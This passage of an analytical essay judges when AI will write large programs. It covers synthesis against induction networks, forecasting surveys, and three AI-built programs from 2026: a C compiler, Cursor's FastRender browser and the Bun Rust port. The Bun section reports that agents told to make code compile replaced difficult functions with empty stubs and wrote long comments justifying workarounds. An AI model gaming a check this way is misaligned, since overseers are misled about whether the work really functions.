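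Their synthesis network reads the examples and writes a program in a small language for editing text. For the months, a correct program is

```
ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1, 3))
```

which takes the first three characters and makes them lower case. The computer then runs this program on April. The induction network reads the same examples together with the word April and outputs "a", "p" and "r", one character at a time. If it follows a rule, the rule exists only in the network's internal numbers.

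Devlin and colleagues built the two networks to nearly identical designs, trained them on the same artificial examples, and tested them on 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. Each network saw four examples per task and had to get six new ones right, with no credit for five. The induction network succeeded on 53% of the tasks. The synthesis network did about as well when it kept only one candidate program per task, but it reached 81% when it kept 100. (A more elaborate synthesis network reached 92%, but it had no induction counterpart.)

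The extra candidates help because the computer can run each one on the four examples and discard any that fails one. An answer like "apr" can't be checked this way because the examples don't include April, so a wider search didn't help the induction network. A wrong program can still pass the check. "Take the first three letters" fits every example, but it is wrong for a user who shortens September to "sept".

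The induction network got some but not all of the six answers right on 33% of the tasks, compared with fewer than 10% for the synthesis network, because a single program tends to be right for every row or for none. Devlin and colleagues think a user filling a whole column might prefer this all-or-nothing behavior, while a user who accepts suggestions one cell at a time might prefer a system that is often partly right.

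Induction's one clear advantage is that nobody has to design a language for it. About a fifth of the Excel tasks needed one particular function that Devlin and colleagues had put into their language, so a synthesis network without that function would have failed all of those tasks. Current models write in general languages such as Python and no longer have this limit. They still benefit from being able to run candidate programs and discard the bad ones, as an agent does when it corrects its own code.

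### Code that sorts a list

Few forecasting questions about AI programmers specify whether a trained network would count. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), from the research group AI Impacts, includes one that does. The task is to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method for sorting a list. The system must produce "code that sorts a list, rather than just being able to sort lists", so a network trained only to sort lists would not count. The task also restricts what the system may be given to work from.

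The same list includes a corresponding task for networks, which is to learn to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in the training set, without being given the form of the solution. According to AI Impacts, the Neural Turing Machine had failed at this, and another network design had succeeded only after training on step-by-step records of sorting, which reveal much of the method. A correct quicksort doesn't have this problem with length, because the same few lines of code sort ten numbers or a million.

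In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares the forecasts of 352 AI researchers in 2016 with those from a second survey in the summer of 2022, which used the same wording. The table shows the median forecast years and his own judgment of when AI first did each task.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Judged met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code that sorts a list | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |

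In 2016, the researchers expected a network that sorts to arrive five years before a system that writes sorting code, but by this grading the code-writing system came first. In 2022, they predicted that system would arrive in three years, although it already existed. Their predicted date for the network became six years later, exactly the time between the surveys. Alexander suspects that respondents often choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for how hard a task seems, whatever the current year, in which case the 2016 date for sorting code was hardly a forecast.

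His verdicts are debatable too, as he says himself. He doesn't name the system that wrote the sorting code, but it was probably Codex, since that appeared in 2021. Its training data from GitHub must have included quicksort many times. Restricting what the system is given means little if the answer was already in its training data. The wording distinguishes code from networks, but not new code from code reproduced from training data.

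Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT with five of the survey's tasks, and the forecasts he gives for those five suggest that the twin task was one of them. That verdict is harder to defend than one on the coding task, which a judge could check by reading the code and running it. To check the twin task, a judge would need to know the length of the longest sorted list in ChatGPT's training data, which outsiders could not find out.

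### Why the threshold needs the exclusion

Suppose forecasters are trying to predict when an AI will produce software that turns recorded speech into text. The AI can write a short script that loads a public collection of recordings with transcripts, sets up a standard network, and adjusts the network's numbers until its output matches the transcripts. The trained network may transcribe speech better than any set of rules a person could write.

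Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes training as a search in a passage posted by Willison (2025). People state an objective, such as accuracy, and a training procedure searches for a network that achieves it. He says this yields programs "we could never hope to write by hand". But the person or AI that starts the search may do very little, because most of what the speech software can do comes from the recordings and the computing power. The training script can have little or no design, and an AI could write it without being able to plan a program of even 1,000 lines.

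A question about "software that does X" would therefore resolve Yes for any X with a good public dataset and a well-known type of network, so it would mostly measure whether good datasets exist rather than how well an AI can program.

### AIs that program programs that program AIs

The Metaculus question *When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?* has no such exclusion. It is separate from the question that Metaculus resolved as July 2021. It resolves when an AI exists that could "(if it chose to!)" comply with a request for a general-purpose programming system that can itself write, "from scratch", a deep-learning system capable of transcribing human speech.

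There are three systems, as in the title: an AI, the programming system it builds, and the speech recogniser that the programming system writes. According to the question's background section, this is of interest because an AI that could design a system able to design other systems could presumably also design a better version of itself, and the improvements might then follow one another quickly.

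Some of the question's commenters argued that AI had already met the condition, and one critic has explained how. The speech recogniser is the easier part, because public speech datasets can be downloaded and any modern coding model can write the usual training script, which is under 100 lines. The programming system can be produced the same way. The first AI writes a script that trains a coding model on public code, and that coding model then writes the script for the speech recogniser. Training a coding model takes an enormous amount of computing, but the criteria set no limit on computing and require only that the AI *could* comply.

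The first AI could satisfy the wording with even less work by writing a few lines of code that pass every request back to the AI and presenting them as the programming system.

The critic doesn't conclude that AI has done anything impressive, because the systems built this way would be mediocre copies of standard designs, while the background section is about AIs that improve on existing ones. Some forecasters may have read "from scratch" as requiring a new kind of network, which would be closer to that aim. But if the new design needn't be good, a model can easily put together a random one that runs but performs badly. The critic also objects to the reasoning behind the question, because being able to build a system to a known design doesn't imply being able to invent a better one.

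Adding the threshold's seventh clause would not fix this question. The speech recogniser has to be a deep-learning system, so banning networks there would contradict the request. Banning them at the middle level would require a general-purpose programming system made only of readable code, and all the capable ones so far rely on trained networks. The question lacks a standard of performance. It could have required the programming system to produce a recogniser that makes fewer errors than the best public one when both are trained on the same recordings with the same amount of computing. The recogniser would then need a better design to meet the standard, because neither system would have an advantage in data or hardware.

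### Programs that are partly networks

Many useful programs combine code and networks. A calendar app might let users photograph a handwritten invitation and add it to the right day. A network reads the handwriting, and ordinary code checks the date, looks for clashes and stores the appointment. Zoellner's market on 2,000-line programs required calls to several AI models. Using a network should not by itself disqualify a program, so a sensible rule, similar to the one for libraries, is that a trained model may supply a feature but not the main function in the specification.

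At the other extreme, a ten-line program sends whatever the user types to a language model and tells it to behave like `cal`. The program might print most months correctly, but its code contains no calendar logic.

A tester can tell the calendar app from the ten-line program by replacing the trained model with a stand-in that always returns the same answer, then rerunning the hidden tests. The calendar app would lose its handwriting feature but pass nearly all the other tests. The ten-line program would fail almost every test. This procedure misleads when all input goes through the network first, as in a voice-operated calendar, because every test then fails however much good code the rest of the program contains. In that case the tester should type in the correct transcripts and see whether the rest of the program works.

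The clause that the program must work is also harder to apply to mixed programs. Even if the code is perfect, a network that reads 98% of handwritten dates correctly gives a user who photographs 40 invitations only a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of a calendar without mistakes, assuming the errors are independent. *SmartLabel*, a method for building programs that contain networks, has a proof that it finds the intended program, but *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) states that the proof assumes the true label is always among those the networks output as possible. A question that allows mixed programs should therefore set an error rate for the network's part and keep the strict tests for the rest.

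Some requests have no good solution except a trained network. A programmer who has to distinguish photographs of cats from those of dogs will train a classifier, and an AI that instead wrote 10,000 lines of rules about ears and whiskers would do worse work to satisfy the clause. For a forecaster interested in programming ability, the easiest option is to exclude such requests. Benchmarks like MirrorCode largely do this already, because their tasks come from programs that people wrote as code.

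The set of such requests changes over time. In 2017 the engineer Pete Warden wrote that teams maintaining hand-written data-processing software kept finding that they could replace it with a trained network. His examples, quoted in Slashdot's *Deep Learning Is Eating Software*, include language translation and the ranking of search results. A forecaster who chose translation as a test of programming before that change would have had to drop it later. According to Slashdot's *AI-Powered Software Delivery Company Predicts 'The End of Programming'*, Matt Welsh, the head of an AI software company, predicted that systems "trained rather than programmed" would replace most software, and that AI would write the simple programs that remained. If he is right, a threshold about large programs made of code will describe less and less of what people want from computers. A question that runs to 2050 should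 therefore fix its list of specifications at the start.

Training code is readable, so an AI that writes it is a different case. If the specification asks for a program that trains networks, with tools for cleaning data, recovering from crashes and comparing results, then the code is the product and can count if it is large enough. If the specification asks for a speech recogniser, the same code is only a means of making one. The newsletter writer Rinesi describes this second case in *ask not what ai engineering can do*, saying that the program is the trained AI, not the code that trained it.

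It makes no difference whether the training code is for the AI's own successor. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write all their code through AI systems, and increasingly have them write the tests too. Models have therefore probably written some of the code that trains newer models. When one of those newer models delivers a calendar program, a judge should examine the program and disregard how the model was made.

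### If only behaviour matters

Excluding trained networks can look arbitrary, because hidden tests compare outputs, and a network that prints every month correctly passes them just as code does. Most users never look inside a program. Devlin and colleagues make a similar point about their Excel task, where the goal is to produce the right text and synthesis and induction are only ways to do it. Karpathy also calls trained networks programs.

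The boundary between a trained network and a written program is also blurred. Anyone can paste a network's numbers into a Python file as a long list and add a few lines of code that multiply and add them. The file is literally source code, but a programmer could study it closely and still not find the leap-year rule.

The usual reply is that people can read, check and change code. Singh, Devlin and colleagues, in an account of RobustFill for Microsoft Research, list interpretability among the problems that generating programs helps to solve. Readability matters most for inputs that nobody has tested. A network that gets every year from 1753 to 2100 right may still fail on 2400. Anyone who reads `year % 400 == 0` can see how the program will treat 2400 and every other year.

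This reply is weaker for large programs than for small ones. Few people will read 10,000 lines of code, especially if a model has put most of them in a single file. The owner could read the code but may rely on tests instead, just as with a network. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will take over some service, such as transcription, should drop the clause, because it doesn't matter for that question what the software is made of. The clause belongs in a question about programming ability, mainly because writing a training script requires so little of that ability.

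The clearest practical difference between a program and a trained network is how they are modified, which a tester can measure without judging style. Suppose the government announces that from 2030 every fifth year will be a leap year. A programmer or an agent can update the program by adding a condition to one function. A network has to learn the new rule from examples, and no calendars for those years exist yet. Somebody would have to generate them, most obviously by writing a program that calculates leap years.

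## Three large AI-written programs judged by the criteria

In 2026, AI agents produced three programs larger than any of the forecasting questions required: a C compiler of 100,000 lines, a web browser of more than a million lines, and a new version of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The original Bun had 535,496 lines. All three programs are ordinary source code, so they meet the threshold's seventh clause. They would also meet the fifth, whether the minimum were 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 lines.

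The other clauses are harder to apply because nobody designed these projects to test the threshold. The makers chose their own tasks, decided how much to help, and described their own results. Two of them work for Anthropic and used its models, and the third works for Cursor, which sells a programming tool. Outsiders have looked at all three programs, but at some more closely than others.

### The C compiler

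*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote the account. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent was in charge, so each claimed a job, such as handling `if` statements, by saving a small file in a shared folder, and the others then chose something else. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000.

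Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, which makes the programs it compiles run faster. It had to be compatible with GCC, a widely used C compiler, and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This is a good specification because anyone can run GCC to find out what a C program should do. He also made some design decisions, such as telling the agents that the compiler should convert each program into an intermediate form that assigns every variable only once, as many compilers do. He left the details and the division of the compiler into parts to the agents, so it seems fair to say that they chose the structure.

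Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He collected existing test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs. He also watched for mistakes the agents made and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes.

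Each agent had been able to work on a different failing test, but compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. To let each agent look for a different bug, Carlini wrote a test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the agent could hand some of the selected files back to GCC and try again, narrowing down which files the new compiler had gotten wrong.

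The rules on help set out earlier allow error messages from a computer but not bug reports from a person. Carlini's later tests are hard to classify because a computer reported the failures, but he wrote the tests in response to mistakes he had already noticed. The compiler meets the second clause if it is read literally, since Carlini doesn't describe writing any of the compiler's code, but not if bug reports count as human help. The press also hedged. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) mentions "minimal supervision", and InfoQ titled its article *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

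Carlini could remove most of this doubt by giving the final tests to a new group of agents and not intervening. He already uses the project to compare models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program.

Opus 4.6's compiler builds a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor, as well as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, Carlini says it can't yet replace a real compiler, and it fails on some projects. He had asked for an optimising compiler, but even with all optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off.

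The compiler also can't produce all of Linux for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. These start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes of code for that stage. The compiler's output takes up more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part, which Carlini describes as cheating. It doesn't need to do this for the other two processor families. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a file that runs, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for his demonstration. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes frequently broke something else.

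Whether this compiler works depends on the standard. The missing assembler and linker matter least, because GCC also relies on separate programs for those jobs. The 16-bit code is a tiny part of Linux, but a PC could not start the compiled kernel without GCC's help. Marcus's "bug-free" requirement would rule the compiler out. The standard for the Manifold market based on his task would probably be looser, since its creator doesn't require the compiler to produce efficient programs. The 99% pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks because the agents could run those tests as they worked. The large programs the compiler builds are stronger evidence because each combines many features of C, though the agents were also working towards building many of those programs.

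This success is compatible with the same model's result on *ProgramBench*, where it fully solved none of the 200 programs, including a small C compiler called tinycc. A compiler that fails 1% of its tests would also count as unsolved there. Runs with Opus 4.6 on ProgramBench cost an average of $11.38 per program, while Carlini spent about 1,750 times as much on one compiler.

Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. It probably isn't one in the traditional sense, since Claude has very likely trained on the source code of existing compilers. GCC is written in C and C++, so the agents can't have copied it verbatim into Rust, but they may have remembered how it works. Carlini doesn't report a search for matching passages in other compilers. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *The Claude C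 Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes design more important. That limits what the compiler shows about original software, because C compilers are among the best-documented programs. Lattner's conclusion doesn't suggest copying, so the sixth clause is met unless somebody finds copied passages.

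### Cursor's browser

Cursor announced its browser, FastRender, on 14 January 2026. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents were at first all equal and claimed jobs much as Carlini's did, but 20 agents got only as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult work. Lin then made some agents planners, which divided up the project, and others workers, which each finished one task. After each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin says that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak.

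Reports of the browser's length vary. Lin gives over 1 million lines in 1,000 files, while Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, claimed more than 3 million lines. Willison later put it at about 1.6 million lines of Rust. The counts probably differ because they were made at different times and include different files, but all of them are far above 50,000 lines.

The cost is even less certain. Lin mentions trillions of tokens but no price. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens and several million dollars without a source. During the interview, Lin showed a screen on which one group of about 120 agents had used 13.4 billion tokens in what appears to be 46 hours. At that rate per agent, 2,000 agents would use about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week. The estimate of 10 to 20 trillion therefore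 looks high, though other runs could have used more.

The browser had an excellent specification. Lin put the published standards for web pages, page styles and JavaScript into the repository, and comments in the code refer to them. For some of the work, the agents could also compare screenshots of their browser's output with correct ones.

It is harder to say how much people helped. Lin says that people could stop a run once it had started but not steer it, and that the longest run lasted about a week. People did more between runs, when they split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and machine. This split seems compatible with the third clause, because the published standards already suggest it and the planners still had to design everything within each stream.

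The main dispute about help concerns the state of the code when Cursor announced it. Two days later, a programmer tried to build it and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly and that the project had no build instructions. Lin told Willison that he had deliberately let agents introduce small errors because checking every commit would have slowed everyone down. He said that other agents soon fixed these errors and that the number of errors stayed stable.

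His explanation is plausible but incomplete. The agents made thousands of commits an hour at the peak, so 100 commits could be a few minutes' work. But if new errors appear as quickly as agents fix the old ones, the whole program may never compile unless somebody stops adding features and makes it run.

On 16 January, a commit to the browser's code finally passed the basic check for errors. The programmer who had tested the 100 commits pointed out on Hacker News that the names and email addresses attached to the changes varied around that time, and suspected that people had repaired the code by hand. The variation doesn't prove this, because it could also come from an engineer running an agent from a different computer. Another commenter reported that the code had compiled about an hour before the announcement, but hadn't noted which version that was.

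A judge should therefore choose one version and apply every clause to it. The latest version at the time of testing did not compile, so it fails the fourth clause. The repaired version runs but may fail the second clause. Someone would have to find the earlier version, but if it exists and the agents produced it alone, it could meet both clauses.

The repaired version displays web pages. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed the new instructions and got a working window in which Google's home page and his own site looked mostly right. The tab had a garbled name, a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button, and a closing quotation mark was repeated several times. Lin later showed him Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but a little slow.

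JavaScript did not work at all. One of the agents had switched it off because the part that runs it wasn't finished. Many websites depend on JavaScript, and its standard was part of the specification, so the browser does not meet its specification. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that Truell claimed only that it "kind of works", and Lin says he never intended people to use it. embedding-shapes proposed that the program should at least compile and show a simple page. The repaired version does both, but that standard seems too low for something called a web browser.

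Cursor also said the agents had built the browser "from scratch", which critics disputed. In the Hacker News thread, pavlov called it a non-functional wrapper for Servo, an existing browser engine in Rust. Another commenter replied that it borrowed little from Servo beyond its package for CSS selectors, which match style rules to parts of a page. Lin answered that the agents had written the code that draws pages and text, most of the page layout code, and the system that runs JavaScript. Willison thought the obvious glitches showed that the browser wasn't just wrapping an existing engine.

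Lin convincingly rebuts the claim that the browser is only a wrapper, but the agents did borrow important parts. They copied Taffy, a library for two common ways of arranging a page, into the project and modified it. Lin told Willison that the agents perhaps should have written such parts themselves, but his instructions hadn't said which libraries they could use. One agent also added QuickJS, a finished JavaScript engine, because it needed one before the agents' own was ready.

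The code that reads JavaScript came from a personal project of Lin's, not from the agents. One commenter couldn't see how this fitted with Lin's claim that the agents had built a JavaScript system. Both can be true, because reading a program's text and running it are separate jobs, and the agents could have written the code that runs it.

A third complaint was that some of the code resembled Stylo, Servo's system for page styles. For example, a function that returns a setting called "quirks mode" has the same name and comment in both programs. Its body is a single line that differs between the two, so the example is weak evidence of copying. Software Improvement Group quotes a stronger point from the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found from the planning documents that the agents had used Servo and Google's Chromium as guides.

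The earlier rule on libraries lets an AI use any library that doesn't perform the main function in the specification. FastRender's drawing and text libraries are easy to accept under this rule. Its layout library, Taffy, is harder to accept because arranging pages is much of what a browser does. But Taffy covers only two layout methods, and the agents wrote code for others, so whether FastRender meets the sixth clause is disputed.

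Software Improvement Group, which sells software analysis, gave FastRender's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in good code. This doesn't affect the threshold, which requires only that the program work. The company also equates the amount of code with 110 years of one person's work, but code size is weak evidence of what the browser can do. After criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a 20,000-line browser that displays pages with styles. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, was impressed with it. By his figure, FastRender has 80 times as many lines.

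The smaller browser had more human help, so it is no better a candidate for meeting the threshold. It fits the view of Gregory Terzian, who works on Servo and posts as polyglotfacto. He guesses that unsupervised AI can't write a browser engine and thinks an expert in web standards should draft the architecture.

### The Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, caused many of Bun's bugs. Rust prevents most such mistakes, but Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the program by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. It may have taken even longer, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one then needs. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's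 *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this is how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

Anthropic had bought Sumner's company in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, so that they would be less likely to accept its justifications for faulty code.

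None of the new code worked at first. Compiling it produced about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 copies of Claude fixed in parallel. The agents then worked through the failing tests. The port took 11 days, cost about $165,000 in computing, and added just over a million lines to the repository.

The specification was the old program's source code, which meets the first clause because source code shows how a program should behave. But it also gave the agents the whole design, which Sumner deliberately kept so that his team could still maintain the program. He prints one function in both languages, and anyone who can follow the Zig version can follow the Rust one. The agents did make some structural decisions. Sumner wanted about 100 separately compiled packages where the old code had one, and agents worked out where to put code with circular dependencies. But they were reorganising an existing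 design, so the port doesn't meet the third clause.

The port fails the sixth clause for the same reason, since the threshold excludes translations. Sumner did nothing wrong, because the program was his team's own. Bun also kept its C and C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. A very strict judge might say that this engine performs Bun's main function, but by that standard the human-written version would fail too.

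Sumner supervised the agents closely. For most of the 11 days, he read their output for bugs and had Claude change its procedures when he found any. At one point he asked for code that compiled, and the agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He says he fixed the process that produced the code and left the code to the agents.

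Willison (2026), in a post also called *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the port as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and Sumner did much of that engineering. Sumner gave plenty of help if bug reports count, but his account suggests that he gave none if only writing or repairing code counts. A judge would want the full record before accepting that he gave none across more than 6,000 commits.

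The port has the best evidence that it works. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. All the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner accepted the code, and he confirmed that they were really running.

Even so, users and developers have since found 19 faults that the port introduced, all now fixed. One came from two similar-looking commands. Zig runs the code inside `assert` in every version of a program, while Rust leaves out `debug_assert!` and the code inside it from the version that users receive. In Bun, that code included a step that added a file to the list that lets a web page update while a programmer edits it, so the port worked in the developers' version but failed for some users. Another fault came from a temporary number that an agent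 left in place, which cut the limit on stored long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

Anthropic has used the new Bun in Claude Code since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0 inside, when the latest public release was 1.3.14. His check confirms that Anthropic shipped the new version, but it doesn't measure how well it works.

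Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is less admiring in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He recalls that the young Sumner took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If that applies to Bun's old code, a faithful translation would keep its weaknesses, and one of the 19 faults did expose a counting error that the agents had carried over from the Zig code. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs that users can still reproduce in the old one, though some of those fixes came after the port and not from the translation itself. Bun very probably works, if that means having no more bugs than the human-written version.

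### The verdicts

| Clause | C compiler | Browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts from a specification | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. No person writes or repairs code | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| 3. Complete program, with its own structure | Met | Met | Not met |
| 4. Works | Disputed | Not met | Met |
| 5. Large enough | Met | Met | Met |
| 6. Not copied | Met | Disputed | Not met |
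| 7. Readable code, not a network | Met | Met | Met |
| **Deciding clause** | **4** | **4** | **3** |

The compiler comes closest to the threshold, and whether it passes depends largely on the fourth clause. A judge who compares it with Carlini's request would say it fails that clause, because it doesn't optimise well and needs GCC to produce a working Linux for a PC. Another judge could reasonably say that it works because it can build Postgres and Redis, and most software has gaps. On that view, the compiler meets all seven clauses if Carlini's tests don't count as bug reports.

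The browser fails the fourth clause because it can't run JavaScript. Someone who wanted only a program that displays simple pages might disagree, but would then have to find out who repaired the build and whether the browser relies too heavily on Taffy. Cursor could show who repaired the build by publishing a record of what its engineers did on 15 and 16 January.

Judges are unlikely to disagree about Bun's structure, since Sumner says he kept the old one, but they may well disagree about whether structure should matter in a forecasting question. Sumner estimates that the port replaced three years of engineers' work, and people now use the resulting program. A question that required only a working program of 50,000 lines would have to resolve Yes. LordNPython's annulled question had similar requirements, but it also required the AI to be free and public, and the model that translated Bun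 was neither in May 2026.
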